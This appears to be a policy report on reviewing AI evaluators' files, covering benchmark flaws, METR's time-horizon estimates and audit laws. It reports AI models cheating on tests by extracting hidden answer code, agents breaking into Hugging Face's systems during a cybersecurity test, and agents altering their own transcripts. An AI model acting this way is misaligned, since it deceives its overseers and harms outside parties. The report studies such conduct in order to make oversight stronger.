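An evaluator may do everything it planned and still get the wrong result because its test marks correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely use to measure their models. Each problem describes a bug in real software, and hidden tests check whether the model has fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they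 reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests, for example, looked for a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. The remaining seven had other faults.

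OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it examined. That is 59.4 per cent of those problems but only 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not examine the other 362. Those problems probably contain fewer tests that reject correct repairs, because o3 solved them consistently. But they could contain tests that accept bad repairs, which an audit of problems that models fail would mostly miss. If reviewers read a random sample of 60 of the 362 and found no faults, they could put the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark at between 16 and about 20 per cent.

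Even 16 per cent of problems being faulty is enough to distort comparisons between the best models. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so faulty tests may partly explain the recent slowdown in progress.

The benchmark had already passed one review. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound. At least 82 of those were unsound by the later audit's standard. Three independent readers can evidently miss the same fault, perhaps because it is hard to foresee every correct repair before models produce them.

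Some scores were also too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description did not mention, and the transcript of the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. But a model can remember an answer without mentioning it, so OpenAI also had GPT-5 try to extract details of each problem from three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, over as many as 15 exchanges. This check required questioning the models, so a reviewer could not do it with only a file of past test runs. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions.

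### How one decision about cheating changed METR's estimate

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

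METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
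| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend.

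METR's usual rule of counting such runs as failures is reasonable, since a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But it may still be able to, and if GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved some of these tasks honestly, 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving the runs out does not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. To find out whether the model can do these tasks honestly, METR would have to close each loophole and run it again.

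A reviewer could check METR's decisions by reading the transcripts alongside the task instructions. She should look at the runs METR classed as cheating and a random sample of those it accepted as honest successes. Every cheating run that METR overlooked counted as a success and raised the estimate. Some cases will be debatable, particularly when the instructions do not clearly forbid a shortcut. METR notes that the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

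METR's exchanges with OpenAI would matter too. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and says readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR was candid to publish this, but outsiders have to take its word. A reviewer with access to the files could check METR's account by comparing the draft with the final version and reading OpenAI's comments.

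### Dividing transcripts between engagements

A reviewer of transcripts, like any reviewer, usually does better to read a few transcripts from many engagements than many from a few. Suppose an evaluator has completed 12 engagements, three of them flawed. In each flawed engagement, 2 per cent of the transcripts show the defect, perhaps because a tool occasionally returned the wrong file. The reviewer has time to read about 400 transcripts and recognises the defect in 80 per cent of the transcripts that show it.

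Any transcript she draws from a flawed engagement has a 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 per cent, chance of producing a finding. If she picks four engagements at random and reads 100 transcripts from each, her chance of noticing the defect in a flawed one is

1 − 0.984^100 = 80 per cent

But there is a one in four chance that none of her four engagements is flawed. Averaged over the number of flawed engagements she might pick, her chance of detecting a flaw is about 64 per cent.

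If she reads 33 transcripts from each of the 12 engagements instead, she has only a 41 per cent chance of noticing the defect in any one flawed engagement. But she is certain to open all three, which gives her 99 transcripts from flawed engagements and a detection probability of

1 − 0.984^99 = 80 per cent

To reach 95 per cent, she would have to read 62 from each, or 744 in all.

The advantage of spreading her reading shrinks if each engagement takes a long time to understand. Suppose that learning each engagement's tasks and tools takes as long as reading 50 transcripts. Reading 100 transcripts from each of four engagements then takes as long as reading 50 from each of six, and her detection probability is 64 per cent either way.

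Some faults, such as a mistake in the scoring code, can affect every run and do not call for this kind of sampling. The reviewer should therefore read the code, the test plan and the list of exclusions for all 12 engagements before she opens any transcripts. If several engagements use the same benchmark, she needs to check it only once, and a fault like those in SWE-bench Verified would count against every engagement that used it.

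She can also improve her odds by choosing some transcripts for their warning signs. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a limit or produced tool errors, models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the model found a shortcut. She should draw other transcripts at random, as with any risk-based sample, in case the defect leaves none of these signs.

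### When an AI system reads the transcripts

Evaluators already use AI systems to read transcripts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI reviewers to search for cheating because it had tested so many models on so many benchmarks that it considered reading every transcript by hand infeasible. An overseer could also use AI reviewers to read an evaluator's files.

Simpler automated searches can miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues investigated why a model had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that it had sometimes refused to take important steps. They then searched the transcripts for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", which turned up a few refusals, but when they read further they found others that used none of those phrases.

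An AI reader can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording, but it makes mistakes of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what had happened. They were investigating a developer's records rather than reviewing an evaluator's file, but the work involved the same kind of reading. They gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, as there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million words or word fragments long.

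The AI readers overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another AI reader reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent's act was deceptive and malicious. The AI readers produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could but often had to defer to it.

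GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. An overseer could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer as a second reader, although two models may still make similar mistakes.

Despite these errors, an AI reader with poor sensitivity can save a human reviewer much work. Suppose each of the 12 engagements in the earlier example has 5,000 transcripts, so that 100 show the defect in a flawed engagement. The AI reader flags only 30 per cent of the transcripts that show the defect, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a flawed engagement it therefore flags 79 transcripts, 30 of them correctly. If the human reviewer reads ten flagged transcripts from each engagement, 120 in all, she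 has about a 97 per cent chance of noticing the defect in each flawed engagement, compared with 41 per cent when she read 33 random transcripts from each.

That gain disappears if the AI reader cannot recognise the defect at all, so the overseer has to measure its sensitivity. AISI's transcript analysis software can compare an AI reader's results with human labels. People need to label some transcripts that the AI reader did not flag, because otherwise the comparison cannot show what the reader missed.

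In the example, people would confirm 30 of the 79 flags. Suppose they also read a random 300 of the 4,921 unflagged transcripts and find four defects. Each transcript they read represents about 16 unflagged ones, so the AI reader would have missed an estimated 66 defects. It would have caught 30 of 96, a sensitivity of 31 per cent. Because the sample turned up only four defects, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 63 per cent. Planting transcripts with known defects would give a more precise figure for less reading, but only for defects like the planted ones.

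A detector that is accurate on one kind of defect may be much less accurate on another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports an experiment with small detectors trained to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. With the most data and access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of lies from honest replies. More training examples often made them slightly worse on the other kinds, possibly because they learned details specific to the original lies. These detectors were much simpler than the AI systems that read transcripts, so the drop may be larger or smaller for those systems. But an overseer that has tested its AI reader only on refusals should not assume it will recognise cheating.

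### Access to models, transcripts and hazardous material

An overseer needs the same rights over an AI evaluator's files as over any other intermediary's, but reviewing them also raises the question of access to the model. Developers resist giving outsiders deep access because it could expose trade secrets or private data. Goyal and her co-authors tested how much access auditors need by varying how far the auditor could see inside a model, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor's detector had.

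What helped auditors most depended on the task. When they estimated how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and more computing power helped most, and seeing inside the model helped little. In a bias audit of a hiring tool, a reviewer should therefore probably press for more data on applicants before asking to see the model's internal workings.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be dishonest. In another experiment, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Their score rose by an average of 0.08 when they could also see the model's raw numerical output, and by a further 0.06 when they could see the last of its internal layers. This matters for the first item in an evaluation file, because an evaluator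 that reaches a model only over the internet can record the version name the developer gave it but may have trouble proving that the developer supplied that version.

In lie detection, access to the model and training data could partly substitute for each other. Detectors that saw only text and word probabilities scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. Detectors that also saw one internal layer scored 0.92 after training on 100. Nearly all the benefit came from that one layer, so an auditor might accept limited access in exchange for more transcripts. The experiments on fairness and dishonest answers used small models that the researchers had built for the purpose, and results for large commercial models may differ.

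If a reviewer may need to rerun a test, someone has to preserve the model. METR's investigators could not query the internal OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. A developer could sensibly lock away a dangerous model while keeping a copy that reviewers may run under supervision. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The file should also include the test environment, since a saved model is of limited use if nobody can rebuild the tools it had.

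One way to protect secrets is to have reviewers read material on the developer's premises, as METR's investigators did. They saw transcripts that OpenAI said it had not redacted, including the models' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. In return, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. They state at the top of the report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

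OpenAI also chose the investigators' first transcripts, about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 selected by a broader search. To test whether the new set was complete, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A reviewer of an evaluator's file could similarly trace a random sample of requests from the developer's log to the saved transcripts.

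Visits of a few days seriously constrain a review. METR's investigators had at first agreed to two days, but needed two more visits to correct and extend their findings. They also used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and asked OpenAI to raise the limit on how fast they could use it. A less cooperative developer could slow the review of an overseer that depends on it for this much help, so the overseer should agree with the developer in advance on time, computing and the right to return.

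A complete transcript may still be inaccurate. METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so an evaluator should keep a second log that the model under test cannot reach.

Some files are dangerous to share. A transcript from a cybersecurity test may contain a working attack, and one from a biology test may contain instructions that could help someone make a weapon. But much of the file carries less risk. Once someone has removed any hazardous passages, an ordinary reviewer could check the model version, the dates in the test plan, the list of exclusions and the exchanges with the developer. A few specialists with security clearance could then read the transcripts in a secure room and judge whether the evaluator scored them correctly.

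An AI reader can also fail to read hazardous material. Safety filters initially interfered with METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol because the transcripts were full of hacking, and OpenAI had to switch off the cybersecurity filters for the investigators. Without that arrangement, an AI reader may skip the most dangerous transcripts, and the reviewer should count those as unread and give them to a person.

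## Who could review AI evaluators under current laws and proposals

As of December 2026, none of the main American AI laws requires anyone to read a sample of an AI evaluator's files. National authorities in the EU can demand the files of some AI certifiers, but those certifiers do not assess the most capable general-purpose models. The organisations that test those models answer mainly to the developers who hire them.

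### What the laws provide

The table includes two California laws, whose texts are in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026). The other laws are the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The last row covers the voluntary accord six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

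| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Who oversees the checker | Records | Right to read the checker's files | Sampling or reinspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, California | Registered AI auditors | Government Operations Agency | Auditor keeps reports and supporting documents for 10 years | After someone reports a violation | No provision |
| SB 813, California | Designated verification organisations | Government Operations Agency | "Adequate documentation", undefined | No provision | No provision |
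| SB 315, Illinois | An auditor the developer hires each year | Nobody | Developer keeps the full report while the model is in use, plus five years | No provision; the state receives a redacted report | No provision |
| RAISE Act, New York | Any outside evaluators the developer uses | Nobody | Developer publishes a summary of their involvement | No provision | No provision |
| EU, high-risk systems | Certifiers called notified bodies | National authorities | Developer keeps the certifier's decisions for 10 years | On request | Monitoring, but no required sample |
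| EU, general-purpose models | The developer and any evaluators it hires | Nobody; the Commission oversees the developer | Developer documents its tests | Only through the developer | Commission may test the model itself |
| White House accord | An external auditor | An official the president chooses | No legal requirement | None that anyone could enforce | None that anyone could enforce |

AB 1405 comes closest to file review in the United States. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California law must register with the state. Auditors must keep documents that show the basis of their results, which a reviewer could read. But the state agency can obtain information only after someone reports a violation. Clients have little reason to report an audit for being too lenient. The auditor's staff are better placed to do so, and the law protects them from retaliation.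 In Medicare, though, complaints seldom revealed the building faults that reinspections found most often.

AB 1405 allows the agency to adopt regulations, but it is unclear whether these could include routine inspections. The registry will list auditors but not their audits, so the agency will have no list of audits to sample from. An evaluator who is asked by a developer to test whether a model can break into computer networks may not be doing a "covered" audit.

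SB 813 is voluntary for developers, according to a California State Senate press release. By 2028 the agency must decide how to designate expert verification organisations and when to suspend them. It must consider misrepresentations in their audit reports and failures to keep adequate documentation. It can hardly judge either without reading files, but the law gives it no express power to demand them. The annual reports the law requires cover methods, funding and governance, not individual audits. The agency could try to solve this by designating only organisations that agree to file reviews. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to set standards for the assessments themselves.

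### Thin files in Illinois, and no audits in New York

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set computing threshold. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no similar duty in California or New York.

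The auditor is entitled to see everything it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read the material on the premises and can limit what it writes down, copies or keeps. Suppose an auditor reads 40 test reports and concludes that the developer ran every test it had promised. If the auditor could take no notes, its file may contain little besides that conclusion, and a later reviewer could not tell whether the auditor had read the reports carefully.

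SB 315 exempts auditors' work papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. Legislators evidently thought this might happen, but they gave the state no specific power to request the papers. Developers can be penalized for failing to commission an audit, with penalties of up to $3 million for a repeated violation, but the law sets no penalty for an auditor who does an audit badly.

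The Illinois auditor could still become a reviewer of evaluators. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the developer commits there to an outside test before each release, the auditor has to check that the test took place and could reasonably ask to see the evaluator's evidence. Whether the developer holds that evidence will depend on its contract with the evaluator.

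New York's original RAISE Act bill would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act, in force from January 2027, instead requires them to describe how they use outside evaluators and summarise the evaluators' involvement in each release. Its rulemaking section may allow the state to ask for more.

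New York may also be able to repeat an evaluator's work. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the governor has launched a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI independently. If the centre tested the same version of a model as a private evaluator, it could compare the results. The centre would need the developer's cooperation, because the act's transparency and reporting rules do not require developers to supply a model for this purpose.

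### Files on request in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives overseers the clearest right to see files. Notified bodies must hand over all relevant documentation, including the developer's, when the national authority that monitors them asks for it. An authority could therefore already draw a random sample of files, but the Act does not require it to, whereas the EU's medical-device rules require a sampling plan.

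This right covers few systems. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed certification, such as medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, developers assess their own systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the high-risk duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

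The EU AI Act creates no certifier for general-purpose models. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer, which might include an outside evaluator's report. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. If such experts tested a model that a private evaluator had already examined, they would in effect be rechecking the evaluator's work. But these powers are meant to check developers, and the Act does not require anyone to compare the two sets of results.

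### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Because it is legally unenforceable, that person could read the auditors' files only if the companies consented. The companies could consent in advance by writing a right of access into each auditor's contract.

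### An auditor of auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a fuller system. They want private auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information, and to examine whole companies as well as individual models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has taken on trust:

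- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The authors recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

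The levels would give a file reviewer a standard to judge against. If the file showed that the auditor had accepted the developer's word about which model it had supplied, the audit might still meet AAL-1, but the file would be weak support for a claim of AAL-2. Without a reviewer, clients and the public would have to trust the auditor's choice of level.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend several checks on auditors. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for independent analysis of audit quality, and the results would be public. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at different tiers. Policymakers would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation.

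Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that such a body might oversee. Their involvement is some evidence that evaluators could tolerate oversight. It is also a reason to scrutinise the accreditation rules, since established evaluators could benefit from rules that keep out competitors.

The comparison with the PCAOB is imperfect because the threat of losing accreditation may be weaker for AI evaluators. An audit firm that loses its registration cannot audit listed American companies, all of which need an auditor. Most AI developers have no legal duty to hire an evaluator, and Illinois does not require its auditors to hold any accreditation. Losing accreditation may therefore have little effect on an evaluator until a law or a large customer requires it. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, which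 would strengthen the sanction.

Evaluators have also begun to write their own standards. AEF-1 (Stosz and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists among these conditions enough access to the model, computing power and time, and freedom to choose methods and present results. A reviewer could check most of these from the contract and correspondence in the file, but without such a check, evaluators are only assessing themselves when they claim to meet the standard.

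### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

When an evaluator visits before a release, the developer chooses which model to show and when. An evaluator who works in the building can watch training, see how staff use unreleased models, and notice when a worrying result disappears from a later draft. Working on site would fill some of the gaps that outside evaluators complain about.

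Embedding lets an evaluator monitor the developer, but it doesn't settle who reviews the evaluator's work. An embedded evaluator who overlooks a problem may leave as little evidence of the mistake as a hospital surveyor would. She may also come to depend on the goodwill of people she sees every day, and her notes may be stored on the developer's computers, where an outside reviewer cannot access them.

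Embedded work also lacks a natural file, because it has no obvious start or end. A reviewer could divide it into weeks and pick some at random. For each of those weeks, the evaluator would show what she asked for, what the developer gave her, what she concluded and what she let pass. She would need to make these records at the time and send their digital fingerprints to someone outside the company.

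### Too few engagements and too few reviewers

Critics of file review for AI evaluators can fairly object that there are few engagements to sample. Suppose five evaluators complete 30 engagements a year between them, and three are flawed. A reviewer who reads 10 at random has a 28 per cent chance of missing all three. With so few engagements, she should read at least the main documents from all 30 and sample only the thousands of transcripts those engagements contain.

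Comparing evaluators remains difficult even when a review body reads every file. One evaluator might have one flawed engagement in six and another three in six, but a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time if the four flawed engagements fell among the 12 at random. A review body should correct each failure it finds and wait several years before ranking evaluators.

Qualified reviewers are scarce too, and most of them work for evaluators or developers. Rival evaluators could review one another, but they may be lenient with a firm that will review them next year, or harsh on a competitor. American audit firms reviewed one another before Congress created the PCAOB. Staff on loan from government institutes would have fewer commercial conflicts. The review body can also assign its specialists to the transcripts and have others do the routine checks.

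### Leaks and capture

Developers worry that each new person who sees their secrets could leak them. This fear is reasonable, since PCAOB staff leaked inspection lists to KPMG. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A reviewer could work under the same terms, provided she can keep notes in a locked room at the developer's office.

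*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange developers' confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A review body could use a similar channel for less sensitive documents, such as test plans and lists of engagements, but should not use it for transcripts that contain working attacks.

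Capture is harder to prevent than leaks. Adan and colleagues propose a test of independence that separates two kinds of control. Design authority is control over what to test, how to score it and what to conclude. Infrastructure authority is control over the necessary computing power, data, funding and model access. An independent evaluator must be able to use its own judgement and publish without undue influence. It must also be able to run and repeat its tests and keep operating from year to year.

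The researchers applied this test to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and to three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model. Kenya might not have been able to repeat the evaluation without help.

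The researchers classified only twelve projects, using documents. That is too few to establish a general rule, and none of the projects reviewed another evaluator's files, but the distinction applies directly to reviewers. The researchers count credits from a provider as partial control, because the provider can withdraw them, and a grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. By that standard, METR's investigators did not fully control their infrastructure, because they depended on free computing from OpenAI, although they wrote their own conclusions.

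A compulsory levy would be safer than donations from developers, because a developer that disliked a finding could not cut off the money. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their AI laws, and a legislature could fund file reviews in the same way.

Government funding brings a different danger, because a government may prefer lenient reviews of companies it regards as national champions, or harsh reviews of a company it has quarrelled with. The SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, which shows how much power the body above an overseer can have. Fixing funding for several years would delay the effect of such pressure, and publishing the selection rules and the number of findings would make the pressure easier to notice.

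### A review scheme for five evaluators

Suppose again that five evaluators complete six engagements each in a year. A small non-profit review body, funded by a levy, could check their work, but no current law would compel anyone to take part. Developers and evaluators would have to accept the scheme in their contracts, perhaps because a government buyer required it.

The review body keeps the list of engagements. The evaluator and the developer each register an engagement separately before testing begins, and report if they abandon it. If developers have registered 31 engagements and evaluators only 30, the review body asks about the missing one. When an engagement ends, the evaluator sends the review body a fingerprint of the complete file. For at least a year, the evaluator keeps the file and the developer keeps the exact model.

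For every engagement, a reviewer checks the contract, model version, test plan, scoring code, list of excluded runs, correspondence with the developer and drafts of the report. If each review takes two days, 30 engagements take 60 days.

She also reads 80 transcripts from every engagement, 60 drawn at random and 20 flagged by an AI reader. If 5 per cent of an engagement's transcripts show a defect and she recognises it in 80 per cent of the affected transcripts she reads, the random 60 alone give her a 91 per cent chance of finding it. If only 2 per cent show the defect, the chance falls to 62 per cent, and the flagged transcripts become more important. At 15 minutes each, the 2,400 transcripts take about 75 working days, or more if some are very long.

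After the files are sealed, the review body draws one engagement at random from each evaluator and reruns part of it. If an evaluator misreports a single engagement, the chance that it is drawn is one in six. The reviewers use the preserved model and the original tools, and the levy pays for the computing. If the evaluator reported success in 30 of 100 independent runs and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent, another 100 runs have better than an 80 per cent chance of revealing the discrepancy. At ten days each, the five reruns take 50 days.

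The total is 185 days, less than one person's working year. The body would still need several part-time reviewers, because nobody is expert in every kind of test and a second person should confirm each finding. It should also plant some faulty transcripts to test its reviewers.

If a failure affects a conclusion about a model still in use, the review body immediately tells the developer and any authority that relied on the evaluation. Once a year it publishes, for each evaluator, the number of engagements, the failures of each kind, the reruns whose results differed from the original, and the findings the evaluator disputes. It withholds hazardous material and trade secrets. Developers can ask it to remove a passage, but the review body decides and publishes how many passages it removed at each developer's request.
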